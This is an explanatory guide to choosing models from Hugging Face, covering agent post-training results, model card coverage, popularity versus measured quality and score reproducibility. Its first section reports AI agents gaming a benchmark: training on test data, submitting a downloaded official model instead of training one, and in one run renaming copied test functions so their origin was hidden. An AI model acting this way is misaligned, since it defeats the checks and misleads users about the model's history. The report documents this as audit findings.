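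On average, though, the official models did much better, scoring 51.1% across all the models and benchmarks, compared with 23.2% for the best agent. The agents had trained each model only for the benchmark it was tested on, so a narrow purpose clearly isn't enough to make a model good.

The 89% also needs some caution. The agent behind it, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, averaged only 30.8% on function calling, and its scores varied enormously between runs. It was also the agent that Rank and colleagues caught training three of the four base models on the function-calling test itself. They gave such runs the base model's score, so the 89% presumably comes from a run that didn't train on the test, but they acknowledge that their check can miss violations.

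Newer agents have narrowed the gap but not closed it. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), which used the same benchmarks, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol trained Qwen3-4B to score 93.5% on function calling, compared with 84.0% for the official version. However, its average across the benchmarks was 36.5%, below the official version's 44.8%. Another agent, running Kimi K3, trained a model that beat the official version on health advice but scored zero on function calling. A user relying on the label "trained for function calling" could not have told these two models apart.

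All of this concerns small language models, so it gives little guidance on whether a dedicated speech model transcribes a particular accent better than a general assistant does. A user can find out only by trying both on their own recordings.

### Training a model or downloading one

The agents in PostTrainBench had unrestricted internet access, and the official version of each model was on the Hub. An agent could have downloaded it, submitted it and outscored every agent that did the training itself. In an early version of the experiment, Claude did download an official version instead of training the base model. Rank and colleagues then explicitly banned this in the instructions and had a second AI agent check the code from each run for violations. If it found one, the run received the base model's score.

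They report one such substitution under the final rules. Kimi K2.5 had tried several times to train Qwen3-1.7B and got only unusable results, so it submitted the official version. It explained why in a comment in its script, which made the swap easy to find. In another run, Claude considered the official model, reread its instructions and went back to the base model.

Agents used the test data far more often than they swapped models. The audit of the newly tested agents produced 23 flags for using test data, 12 of them for Claude Opus 4.6, which had 84 runs. One cause was a misleading label on the Hub, where the "train" section of the function-calling dataset contains the test questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often assumed from the name that this section was training data. Opus 4.6 was more clearly at fault in at least one run, where it renamed functions copied from a coding test in a way that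 hid where they came from.

Kimi's swap came after repeated failures, and agents have since become better at training. Across the 1,338 runs in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents completed the whole process and improved on the base model on every benchmark. They may have less reason to cheat in this way now, although Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags in PostTrainBench. *MMPostTrainBench* (2026), a similar test with models that also handle other media, also resets flagged runs to the base score. Its reported audit covers only one selected run per benchmark, while each score is the average of three runs.

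Outside a benchmark, downloading the official model would usually have been the right decision, because the model was better on average and downloading it took minutes instead of hours. The user would still need to know. If a company asked for a model trained on its own data and received a renamed download, it would be wrong about the model's history and possibly its licence.

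## Reading a model card: what is usually there and what is missing

Uploaders can leave out any part of a model card, so a reader who doesn't know what a complete card contains can easily miss the gaps.

### The template, section by section

*Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) describes the nine model card sections that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. The table's right-hand column gives the question each section should help a user answer.

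| Section | What the uploader should record | The user's question |
|---|---|---|
| Model Details | Developer, date, version, type, licence, contact | Is this the right version, and may I use it? |
| Intended Use | Tasks and users the model is for, and similar uses it is not for | Is my task in scope? |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that affect the results | Do my users and my cameras or microphones differ from those? |
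| Metrics | Which scores the developer used and how to calculate them | Do the scores count the errors I care about? |
| Evaluation Data | Test datasets and the reason for choosing them | Does the test resemble my data? |
| Training Data | What the model learned from | Has it seen anything like my data? |
| Quantitative Analyses | Separate results for each factor and for combinations | Does it fail for one group? |
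| Ethical Considerations | Sensitive data, foreseeable risks, steps taken | Could it harm someone in my product? |
| Caveats and Recommendations | Anything else | What should I test first? |

A good card can answer some of these questions in a minute. Bhat and colleagues praise the card for PeopleNet, a model in Nvidia's own catalogue that finds people, bags and faces in colour images of 960 by 544 pixels. According to the card, the model may miss objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, objects that are more than 20% hidden, and anything in poor light. A shop with a camera in a dim stockroom would know to choose another model, or at least to test this one there first. In contrast, a card on the Hub describes its model as a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model", which leaves it unclear whether the model can handle tweets as well as news articles.

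### What 32,111 cards contained

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) covers all 74,970 models that were on the Hub on October 1, 2022. Of these, 32,111 (43%) had cards. Uploaders name their sections differently, so the researchers sorted the sections into common types by keywords in their headings and text. The table shows how many cards had each of five section types.

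| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81.0% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39.0% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47.0% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67.0% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9.0% |

These percentages cover only models that have a card. When models without one are included, only about 7% had an evaluation section. Most uploaders described how they made the model, but far fewer described how well it worked or where it failed. The average card was 191 words long, compared with 521 for the top 100.

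The sections in a model card aren't always useful. Liang and colleagues used software to group the sentences in each section by topic, and found sentences about results, such as accuracy figures, in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections. That would be about 4% of all cards. The true figure is probably higher, because the researchers removed tables before the analysis, and uploaders often put their results in tables.

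Among the top 100 models, 89.2% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model is for demonstration only. Such a disclaimer may protect the uploader, but it doesn't help a user predict which inputs will fail. A warning that a summarizer may ignore everything after the first 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) is much more useful.

Some sections are only headings. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) reports on a random sample of 378 cards from July 2022, read by hand. About 52% had an intended-use section, but the section was empty in 31% of all the cards, so only about a fifth had any text under that heading. Only one card had a section on ethical considerations. A keyword search may count an empty heading as a filled section, so some of Liang and colleagues'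 rates could be too high.

### The experiment with 42 new cards

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card increases a model's downloads. They chose 42 models from the 5,000 most downloaded. All 42 were created in 2021 or 2022 and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write.

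They added the cards in two batches in November 2022 and compared downloads in the three weeks before and after. A control group of 92 similar models kept their old cards. The estimated effect is the change in the treated models minus the change in the control group:

$$\text{effect} = (T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

$T$ and $C$ are the average weekly downloads of the treated and control models, with each model's downloads divided by its earlier average. Dividing stops one very popular model from dominating the result, and subtracting the control group removes changes that affected the whole Hub.

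In the first batch, with 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as the control group's 2.4%. In the second, with 16 models, they rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the control group showed no significant change.

Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden the effect in the first batch. This explanation is weak because the holiday fell on November 24, within three weeks of both uploads, and would have affected the control models too. The batch that showed an effect had only 16 models, so the experiment is modest evidence that a detailed card can increase downloads.

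The study doesn't show that the cards helped anyone choose a better model. The researchers measured server requests, so downloading an unsuitable model counted as much as downloading a suitable one. The study also doesn't show why downloads rose. People may have read the new cards and trusted the models more, or the added text may have made the models easier to find. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads, but this is even weaker evidence that cards attract users, since uploaders have more reason to document a model that is already popular.

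### Newer counts, and why they disagree

*Responsible AI in the OSS*, a 2025 conference paper by Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, examined 456,545 models that were on the Hub and ready for use in June 2024. Evaluations were documented for only 15.9% of them, and risks for 2.2%. Liang and colleagues' figures for 2022, converted to shares of all models, are about 7% for both evaluation and limitations. Documented evaluations may have become more common and warnings rarer, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two studies defined these categories differently.

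In a smaller group of 7,902 models with open licences and enough information, uploaders who reported an evaluation were more likely to document risks. But among 789 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, higher-scoring models were less likely to have risk documentation, so a high rank is not a sign of a careful card.

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) report much better coverage than Chakraborti and colleagues. Of the 100 Hub cards they analysed in December 2025, over 90% covered evaluation metrics, about 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias, though many of the safety sections were superficial. They don't explain how they picked the cards, but the much higher rates suggest that well-known models were heavily represented.

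Even long cards for popular models have gaps. For *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) started from the 1,000 most popular models and kept only original models with English cards of at least 1,000 words, one per organisation, which left 48 cards. Eleven named no test dataset, 19 listed no unsuitable uses, and 30 didn't give the memory needed to load the model. Forty-four gave no results for combinations of groups, such as older women, although Mitchell and colleagues had specifically asked for them.

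Samples of popular models make the Hub look better documented than it is. Bhat and colleagues found no significant difference between the 100 most downloaded models and somewhat less popular ones, but every model in their Hub sample had more than 5,000 downloads a month. Popularity may help distinguish documented models from the many undocumented ones, but it may be of little use in judging which popular model has the better card.

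### Why cards stay thin

At 40 minutes a card, someone who uploads 50 variants of a model would need about 33 hours just to write the cards. Filling in the evaluation section properly also means running tests, and reporting results for separate groups requires labelled data for each group. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that small volunteer teams may lack the resources for this, and that developers may worry that listing risks will drive users away.

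Uploaders face little penalty for not writing a thorough model card. According to Bhat and colleagues, Hugging Face does not check a card's content before publication. The 50 Hub cards they studied contained about as much information as GitHub READMEs that never mentioned model cards. Hugging Face staff had written at least four of the 50 on behalf of the models' creators.

The card of a quantized or finetuned model is often copied from its parent's card, as Toma and colleagues found when they compared a compressed version of Llama 2 with the original. Any copied scores come from tests of the parent, so a long card can contain almost no evidence about the model in the repository.

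### Prompting developers while they work

Bhat and colleagues thought developers should write the card while building the model, and made a tool called DocML to encourage this. It adds a panel to JupyterLab, a program in which many data scientists write code. The panel shows the template's sections, briefly explains each one, and links to good examples. It also warns developers about empty sections before they export the card. Developers can link a section to the code it describes, so they can find the relevant text when the code changes.

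The researchers tested DocML with 16 people, eight of whom used it and eight of whom did not. Everyone received a poor card with three errors, completed the documentation for one model, then built a second model and updated the card. Three of the DocML users added ethical considerations, such as the model's use of race as an input, and none of the other group did. The DocML users also kept the notes in their code more consistent with the card.

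DocML did not help its users correct the card. Together they fixed nine of a possible 24 errors, while the other group fixed ten. The study was also too short and artificial to show whether people would keep using the tool. All 16 participants had just been told about the template, and the researchers were recording them.

### Cards written by language models

A language model can fill in the whole template within minutes. Toma and colleagues tested this with MCGenie, which uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They removed the existing cards from their 48 repositories and gave Gemini the remaining text files, such as `config.json`, along with the research paper if there was one. Gemini did not receive the weights or run the models. It had to cite a source for every statement and write "Insufficient information" where it found none.

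The generated cards had an average similarity of 0.9 to the originals, on a scale where 1 means practically the same meaning, but this measure isn't very sensitive. When the researchers generated the cards again without the papers, the typical similarity to the first generated version was still 0.91, even though the sections for citation and for the choice of training data were now blank in all 26 affected cards.

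To check accuracy, Toma and colleagues had language models compare each section with the source files. These judges found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards, and usually only one wrong section in each of the others. One of the two main judges was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also written the cards, and no person verified the verdicts. The check also covered only whether statements match the source files, which sometimes contradict each other. For OpenAI's speech model Whisper large-v3, the generated card lists 80 frequency channels for the audio input, as the paper does, but the configuration file lists 128.

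MCGenie makes some information easier to find. Seven of its cards didn't explain how the developers prepared the training data, compared with 20 of the originals. But it also lost information that the uploaders had written. The number of cards without caveats rose from three to 12, and the number without a licence rose from 14 to 25, perhaps because the licence was recorded only in the card that the researchers had removed. Generated cards are most needed for obscure repositories with no paper or card, but these are also where the generator has the least information to use.

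Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built *MetaGAI*, a larger benchmark of 2,541 models and datasets, to compare language models at this job. For each entry, three small language models drafted a reference card from the paper, the GitHub page and the Hub page, and a larger one merged the drafts. The language model under test then wrote a card from the paper alone. One of its scores is

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{fields filled in both cards}}{\text{fields filled in the reference card}}.$$

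This counts a vague sentence the same as an exact figure, so three language models also rated the text from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy and usefulness. GPT-5-Mini scored 4.28 for the quality of its model cards but only 0.22 for completeness, while Gemma-3-27B scored 3.94 and 0.73. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct scored highest on both, with 4.55 and 0.79, but it had also selected the evidence for the reference cards, which may have given it an advantage.

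Some fields are filled in but contain no useful information. The three models used to draft cards agreed closely on ethical considerations, mainly because the sources had little on the subject and all three wrote similar placeholder text. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating generated cards as drafts for a person to check.

Automatic documentation adds new information when the software has measured something. In Liang and colleagues' data, 542 of the 639 environmental sections came from Hugging Face's automatic training tools, which could report emissions because they had run the training. MCGenie and the systems in MetaGAI only rearrange what somebody has already written.

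### An order of reading

A person can reject most unsuitable models quickly by reading the card in this order:

1. Check the parent model. If the card repeats the parent's text, assume that the scores belong to the parent too.
2. Read the licence and the intended and unsuitable uses.
3. Look at the sample code for input requirements, such as the language, maximum length or audio sampling rate.
4. Read what the test data was before looking at the scores.
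5. Look for specific failures in the limitations section and skip the general disclaimers.
6. If there are no results, follow the link to the paper. If it has none for this exact model either, treat the performance as unknown.

A program needs a slightly different routine because it can't rely on the headings. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 section names in their 100 cards, including 97 for usage information.

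1. Read the metadata and `config.json` first. For technical details such as input size, trust the configuration file over the card, since the software uses it to build the model.
2. Match sections by meaning instead of by exact heading. A language model can sort a card into the standard template, but Toma and colleagues found that theirs added or distorted something in about 10% of the subsections, often by inventing a list of intended users.
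3. Store each claim with the sentence it came from, and mark passages that also appear in the parent's card.
4. Record an empty section as "unknown", never as "no known limitations".
5. Treat everything in the card as a claim to test, and never follow instructions that appear in it.

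## Checking performance claims and popularity against measurement

Users rarely have time to test every candidate, so they often rely on a model's popularity or the scores in its card. Checking whether either is a good guide requires running the models. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) did this for sentiment analysis, the task of classifying a text as positive, negative or neutral.

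### Five hundred sentiment models

In August 2024, Kadasi and colleagues identified 1,207 models on the Hub that sort text into three sentiment classes, and kept the 500 most downloaded. The top 100 accounted for more than 99.99% of all downloads among the 1,207, so the other 400 they kept had hardly been downloaded.

Four annotators checked the cards for 39 elements from Hugging Face's template, making about 78,000 judgements. They marked each element as fully present, partly present or missing, and the majority decided. "Partly present" covered information in the wrong section or in a linked paper. The table shows how many of the 500 models had no information on some of the main elements.

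| Element | Models with no information |
|---|---|
| Out-of-scope use | 99% |
| Bias, risks and limitations | 96% |
| Direct use | 85% |
| Training procedure | 85% |
| Training data | 68% |
| Training settings (hyperparameters) | 59% |

About 60% of the models had no reported score, so for most of them there was no performance claim to check.

For 23% of the models, the annotators couldn't tell what the output meant. These models return labels such as `LABEL_0` and `LABEL_1`, and nothing in the repository explains which one is positive. A program that guesses the order wrong would classify complaints as praise. A developer can find the right order in a minute by running the model on a few sentences with an obvious sentiment, but a controller that only reads descriptions has no way to run this test.

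### Popularity and measured quality

Kadasi and colleagues ran the 500 models on three public datasets: tweets, Amazon product reviews and sentences from financial news. They scored each model by F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$. For the class "negative", precision is the share of the texts the model labelled negative that are negative, and recall is the share of the negative texts that the model found.

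$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose a dataset has 80 negative tweets, and a model labels 50 tweets as negative, 40 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.62. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three classes, so a model can't get a high score by handling only the most common class well.

To compare F1 with popularity, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks the $n$ models once by downloads and once by F1, and takes the difference $d$ between each model's two ranks:

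$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

The researchers also split each dataset by difficulty. They trained a separate language model, RoBERTa, on each one and tracked its confidence in the correct answers. Texts it consistently got right were counted as easy, and those it kept getting wrong as hard. The last column of the table gives the correlation after they trained all 500 models further on the dataset in question.

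| Test | Downloads and F1 | Likes and F1 | Downloads and F1, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, easy | 0.27 | 0.16 | −0.09 |
| Tweets, hard | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Reviews, easy | 0.26 | 0.14 | −0.13 |
| Reviews, hard | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Financial news, easy | 0.20 | 0.19 | −0.07 |
| New Reddit comments | 0.27 | 0.14 | not tested |

Downloads are a slightly better guide to quality than likes, but both are weak. If downloads and quality followed a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.27 would mean that the more downloaded of two models scores better about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Downloads are even less useful to a developer who plans to train the model further, because their correlation with quality after that training is close to zero and sometimes negative. Newer models did slightly worse than older ones, so choosing the newest wouldn't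 have helped either.

The true correlation among comparable models may be somewhat higher, because many of the 500 models are for German, Arabic, Russian, Indonesian or other languages, while the tweets and financial news are in English. Kadasi and colleagues' main example of a popular but weak model is `oliverguhr/german-sentiment-bert`, which ranked 12th by downloads and 266th by F1 on the easy tweets. It is a German model, so its poor results on English tweets don't show that its German users chose badly.

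Some of the 500 don't appear to be sentiment models. When a model's name lacked the word "sentiment", the researchers ran a sample text through it and looked for output labels such as "positive" or "neutral". That probably let in models like `cnut1648/biolinkbert-mnli`, whose name suggests that it judges whether one sentence follows from another, because such models also use the label "neutral". Filtering by task tag wouldn't have separated them from sentiment models, since both carry the same broad text-classification tag.

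### Better models that few people download

*Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) avoids the problem of mixed tasks by comparing only models with the same ancestor. The study tested over 2,000 derived models from four families of language models on 2,500 questions about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. It defines a "hidden gem" as a model that is in the top 1% of its family by performance and beats every model in the top 1% by downloads.

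They found such gems in every family. The largest gain was in school mathematics, where the best popular Mistral-7B model answered 40.6% of the questions correctly and a little-used descendant answered 80.7%. In the Llama-3.1-8B family, the best score rose from 83.2% to 96.0%. Over 90% of the gems had no documentation of performance relevant to their strength, so a user reading the cards would have had no reason to pick them.

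The same data also contain a good argument for popularity, as the table of overall scores shows.

| Family | Random model | Best popular model | Best model of all | Rank of best popular model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.8% | 71.6% | 73.2% | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.9% | 78.3% | 79.1% | 30 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.1% | 55.6% | 69.6% | 62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1% | 71.3% | 74.7% | 41 |

In three of the four families, choosing the best popular model, typically an official release, would have achieved most of the available improvement over a random choice. Kahana and colleagues explain that most uploads are poor or broken. Popularity therefore helps users avoid bad models, although dozens of less popular models may be better than the popular ones.

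Some of the gems' lead is probably luck. If you test several hundred models on the same questions and report the best one, its score will tend to be a little higher than it would be on new questions. That could account for the lead of 0.8 points in the Qwen2.5-7B family but not for a lead of 40 points. A more serious possibility is that some gems were trained on the test questions, which are public. The main text of the paper doesn't address this, so anyone who finds a gem this way should test it on new questions before relying on it.

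### What popular models have in common

Popular models tend to have longer model cards. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 66,909 models that had at least two likes, at least 300 MiB of files and about six months on the Hub by the end of February 2026. They ranked the models once by downloads and once by likes, and each time compared the top 10% with the bottom 80% on 31 features.

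The clearest difference was in card length, with a median of 451 words for the most downloaded models and 234 for the rest. The popular models' cards also had more code examples and more links to papers and GitHub. But the two groups overlapped a lot. If you picked one model at random from each, the popular one would have the longer card about 65% of the time.

Wu and colleagues then trained a classifier on 26 of the features. Given one popular and one unpopular model, it would rank the popular one higher about 86% of the time when popularity is measured by downloads, and 85% when it is measured by likes. None of the features requires running the model or measures how well it works. The closest is whether the metadata report any test results, and that was not among the 15 features that had at least a small effect.

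Kadasi and colleagues found a similar pattern. Card completeness had a correlation of 0.62 with downloads but only 0.15 to 0.23 with F1, except on the hard tweets.

Neither study shows that documentation causes popularity, since well-known laboratories may both write longer cards and make better models. But a system that ranks candidates by downloads, as HuggingGPT did, may partly select for thorough writing or a famous name, even if nobody has deliberately inflated the count.

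### The claim that 88% of authors overstate performance

Kadasi and colleagues state in the abstract of their published paper that about 88% of model authors "overstate their models' performance", but their experiment doesn't support the conclusion that nearly all uploaders report false scores.

Checking a reported score means repeating the test behind it. Kadasi and colleagues couldn't do this for most models, because almost no model authors had described their test data in enough detail. Instead, they ran each model on their three datasets and compared the results with the score on its card, which came from a different dataset. About 88% of the models scored lower on the researchers' datasets.

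The same pattern would appear if authors reported their scores honestly. Someone who trains a model on hotel reviews usually sets some of the reviews aside and tests the model on those. If it scores 0.90 there and 0.65 on tweets, the 0.90 is still correct for hotel reviews. The drop shows that the model transfers poorly to other kinds of text, which users should know, but it isn't evidence of exaggeration. In the body of the paper, the researchers repeat the claim that 88% of authors overstated their scores, but they also conclude, more modestly, that many authors don't test their models on enough kinds of text.

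The percentage also covers far fewer than 500 models. About 60% had no reported score. According to a footnote, the researchers also excluded 10% because they didn't report macro F1, and about 4% because of errors during the evaluation. The most natural reading is

$$500 - 300 - 50 - 20 = 130,$$

so the 88% would be about 114 models. The footnote is ambiguous, and other readings give a total of about 30 or about 180. On any of these readings, the finding concerns a minority of the 500, and the authors who reported no score can't have overstated anything.

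The researchers could have checked some of the models more fairly. About 77 of the 500 disclosed their training data, and about 55 of these had trained on one of the three datasets the researchers used. If such a model's card gave a score for the same dataset, the researchers could have rerun that exact test, and a large gap would have been real evidence that the score was wrong. The 88% figure combines any such cases with comparisons between unrelated datasets.

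### The drop on new data

The second headline figure comes from testing the models on text they were unlikely to have seen. The researchers collected 16,000 comments from Reddit forums about ten Asian countries, most of them on politics. They used three popular sentiment models to select 1,000 comments with a balance of positive, negative and neutral ones. Four students then labelled the sample. The mean F1 was 0.74 in the model cards and 0.41 on the Reddit comments. Random guessing would give about 0.33 if the three classes were equally common.

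A user who moves a model to a new kind of text should expect its score to drop, but probably by less than 0.33. The two averages apparently cover different models, because the researchers ran all 500 on Reddit but only some had a reported score. The Reddit average therefore includes models for other languages. It may also include models with unclear labels such as `LABEL_0`. If the researchers matched such a label to the wrong sentiment, even an excellent model would get a terrible score, and the paper doesn't explain how they decided which sentiment `LABEL_0` stood for.

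The students' labels were also unreliable. Their agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Political comments are often sarcastic, and if people disagree about whether a comment is negative, no model can match all of them.

### When the same test gives different scores

Two honest evaluators can get very different results when they run the same test on the same model. In a well-known case, Meta's language model LLaMA-65B was reported to score both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge (EvalEval Coalition, *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*). *Rollout Cards* (2026) says the weights were identical and lists the case among 22 discrepancies in how evaluators report success on a task.

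Evaluation settings alone can change a model's benchmark score by 15 points. One program may check which answer letter the model considers most likely, while another compares the probabilities of the full answers. The number of worked examples in the prompt also affects the score. A model card that lists only "MMLU: 63.7" omits these settings, so a user who gets 48.8 can't tell whether the card is wrong.

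Even one company can calculate a score in two ways. *Rollout Cards* reports that Meta's model card for Llama-3.1-70B and Meta's separate notes on its evaluations use different kinds of average. A micro average counts every question equally, while a macro average counts every subject equally. Suppose a model gets 90% of 900 history questions right and 50% of 100 law questions. The same answers then give a micro average of 86% and a macro average of 70%.

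Few published scores come with enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examines 5,079 results from eight organisations for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Of these, 98% lack at least one item on a minimal list of information needed to reproduce them. In 11 cases, the same model had clearly different scores under different settings. The paper's example is Llama 3.2, for which Hugging Face reports 20.9% and Arcadia Impact reports 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so part of that gap could come from comparing different models.

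Comparisons with rival models can also mislead when developers copy the rivals' scores from other reports. *The novelty exposed* (2026) covers 40 technical reports on language models with downloadable weights. Developers copied some or all of their rivals' scores in 22 of them, and reran every model under the same set-up in only eight. A three-point lead over a copied score may come from the model or from different test settings. Eight of the 40 reports include a third-party evaluation.

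To check a score by rerunning the test, you need the exact version of the weights, the dataset and the part of it used for testing, the prompt, the generation settings and the averaging method. An ordinary classifier should then give almost exactly the reported number, so even a small difference is worth investigating. A language model that picks its words partly at random needs several runs. The card may also contain instructions that affect the result. *Made in Hungary* (2026) points out that the card for Qwen3-4B recommends particular settings for the model's reasoning mode and warns against always taking the most likely next word. A tester who ignored that warning could wrongly conclude that an accurate card was false.

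### Test questions in the training data

A score can be reproducible and still misleading if the model was trained on material from the benchmark. *Made in Hungary* describes a case that the developers of the chat model ChatPULI disclosed. They included 7,344 prompts from HuLU, a Hungarian benchmark, in its training data, and they attribute part of its improvement on HuLU to those prompts. A rerun would confirm the high score, but the score would be a poor guide to how the model handles new Hungarian questions.

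The developers of another Hungarian model, Racka, tested it on HuLU's public validation questions instead of the held-out test set used for the official leaderboard. They mentioned this only in a table caption. Their score can't be compared with the official ones, though it isn't necessarily inflated. A program that copied the score without the caption would omit this information.

Developers can also train on test questions by accident, for example by trusting a section mislabelled "train", as agents did in PostTrainBench. A developer may therefore honestly state in a model card that they trained only on training data, and be wrong.

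Some tests are little or no help in choosing between models. In the Hungarian evaluations, every model scored exactly 27.5 on one task. MMLU has become too easy to separate top models well. By February 2026, they were scoring above 91% on it, according to Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026).

### Evaluation results on the Hub

Scores in model cards often come from the model's author, as Hugging Face acknowledges in *Evaluate on the Hub*. In February 2026, Hugging Face launched a system that lets other people add scores too. The system started with four benchmarks and is still unfinished.

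The system connects two kinds of repository. The repository of a benchmark dataset contains a file, `eval.yaml`, that specifies how to run the test, and its page displays a leaderboard. Hugging Face has to approve each benchmark. A model's repository stores its scores in a folder called `.eval_results`, and the Hub shows them on the model's page and copies them to the leaderboard. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* gives this example of a complete entry:

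```yaml
- dataset:
    id: Idavidrein/gpqa
    task_id: gpqa_diamond
  value: 0.412
```

The date, the source and notes on the settings are optional, so an entry can be just as hard to check as a bare number in a model card. Entries can also use different scales. The score above is apparently a fraction, while another example on the same page is 20.90, presumably a percentage. A program that compared the raw values would rank them wrongly.

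Anyone can submit a score for any model by opening a pull request, and the Hub shows the score even if the model's author hasn't accepted it. Badges give some information about where a score came from, but most don't mean that anyone has checked the score.

| Badge | When the Hub shows it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The entry has a valid token showing that the test ran on Hugging Face's machines with Inspect, an open-source evaluation tool | Whether the model had trained on the questions |
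| Community | A user submitted the score in a pull request that is still open | Whether the user ran the test correctly, or at all |
| Source | The entry links to logs or another source | Whether the source is right |
| Leaderboard | The entry links to the benchmark | How anyone obtained the score |

Only the "verified" badge involves a check on the evaluation, and software does the checking. The documentation doesn't require whoever runs the test to be independent of the model's author, so an author could presumably earn the badge by running the test through Hugging Face's service. That result would still be much better evidence than a number the author typed in.

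"Verified" can also mean only that the source of a result has been confirmed. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of institutions that collects evaluation results, gives its own checkmark to results that an organisation submits through its official Hugging Face account. The checkmark doesn't mean that anyone repeated the test.

Hugging Face explains that if a model author disputes a community score, they can close its pull request and the score disappears from the model's page. This lets authors remove wrong or malicious scores, but also accurate ones they don't like. The scores that remain may therefore be better than the full set. The closed pull request probably stays in the repository's discussion history, where a person could find it, but a program that reads only the current scores would miss it.

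EvalEval's collection is a partial remedy. It holds about 229,000 results for more than 22,000 models, with fields for the settings and for who ran the test. The EvalEval Coalition provides a tool that opens pull requests to add these results to model pages on the Hub, with a link back to the full record. The tool first checks whether the page already has a score for the same test and flags any conflict. If the model's author closes the pull request, the original record remains in the collection.

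The tool currently handles four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE and GSM8K. They test knowledge and reasoning, mostly in text, so they are little help in choosing a speech recogniser or an object detector. Hugging Face acknowledges that the system won't stop developers from training on test sets. A program that uses these results should keep each score together with its badge, source and settings, and treat a missing score as unknown, since the author may have removed it.

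## Shortlisting candidates and testing them on your own task

Suppose a developer wants to sort transcripts of German customer calls into six subjects, such as billing and delivery. The developer needs a model that is licensed for commercial use, runs without a graphics processor and classifies these calls accurately. Descriptions can help with the first two conditions, but the developer has to test for accuracy. Nobody can test thousands of models by hand, so the developer first needs a shortlist of perhaps ten.

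### Matching a request to descriptions

Liu, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *PTMPicker*, put the user's request and the model descriptions into the same form before comparing them. Their template has 33 fields, and a user fills in only the ones that matter. The developer's request might look like this:

```json
{"function": "Sort transcripts of customer calls by subject",
 "input_format": "German text",
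 "output_format": "One of six subjects",
 "license": "Must allow commercial use",
 "hardware": "Must run without a graphics processor"}
```

PTMPicker then works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads each model card and fills in as many fields as it can.
2. The program compares the fields about the model's function with the request and ranks the models by similarity.
3. For conditions such as licence, hardware and bias, a language model judges whether each candidate complies.
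4. The program removes the candidates that fail and returns the top ten.

The third step prevents some needless rejections. If a user needs a licence compatible with MIT, a model under Apache 2.0 may be acceptable, even though the names don't match. Liu and colleagues describe the second step as a comparison of embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, but the method they name is BM25, a standard formula for matching keywords. With BM25, a search for "speech recognition" could miss a card that only mentions "transcription".

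Liu and colleagues collected 543,949 models from the Hub, but only 253,561 had a card with any content. For the experiment they kept the 5,069 of these with at least 2,000 downloads in the past month, less than 1% of all the models collected. The reported 85% success rate therefore applies to popular models with cards, and is weak evidence of how well PTMPicker searches the whole Hub.

The 85% comes from 100 requests. Two of the researchers read the top ten results for each and decided whether any met the request. In 74 cases at least one model met it fully, and in 59 the first result did. In the other 11 successful cases, the best result met only part of the request. For example, they counted a detector of forklifts and people as a partial match for a request for object detection and segmentation in live video.

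"Qualified" therefore means that the description fits the request. Liu and colleagues don't report running any of the recommended models, so a model with an inaccurate description that fit the request would have counted as a success. They also didn't compare PTMPicker with an ordinary keyword search on the Hub, so it isn't clear how much the template helps.

GPT-4 wrote the requests by altering the records of existing models, for instance by turning the record of a Mongolian speech recogniser into a request for Mongolian text-to-speech. These requests use the vocabulary of model cards and are divided into fields. Real users may leave out the language, ask for two incompatible things or use words that no uploader would. They may also need a certain accuracy on their own data, which was not tested in any of the 100 judgements.

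The method is still useful for making a shortlist, and a developer can follow it without the software. The important part is separating the conditions that can be settled by reading a model card or configuration file from those that need a test.

### Estimating how well a model will transfer

Transfer estimates rank models by how well they are likely to perform after further training on the user's task. The user runs labelled examples through each candidate once and records the numbers the model produces internally. A formula then estimates how easily these numbers separate the user's categories. LogME, for example, estimates how well a simple linear model could predict the labels from them. This takes much less computation than training every candidate, but the user still has to download and run them all.

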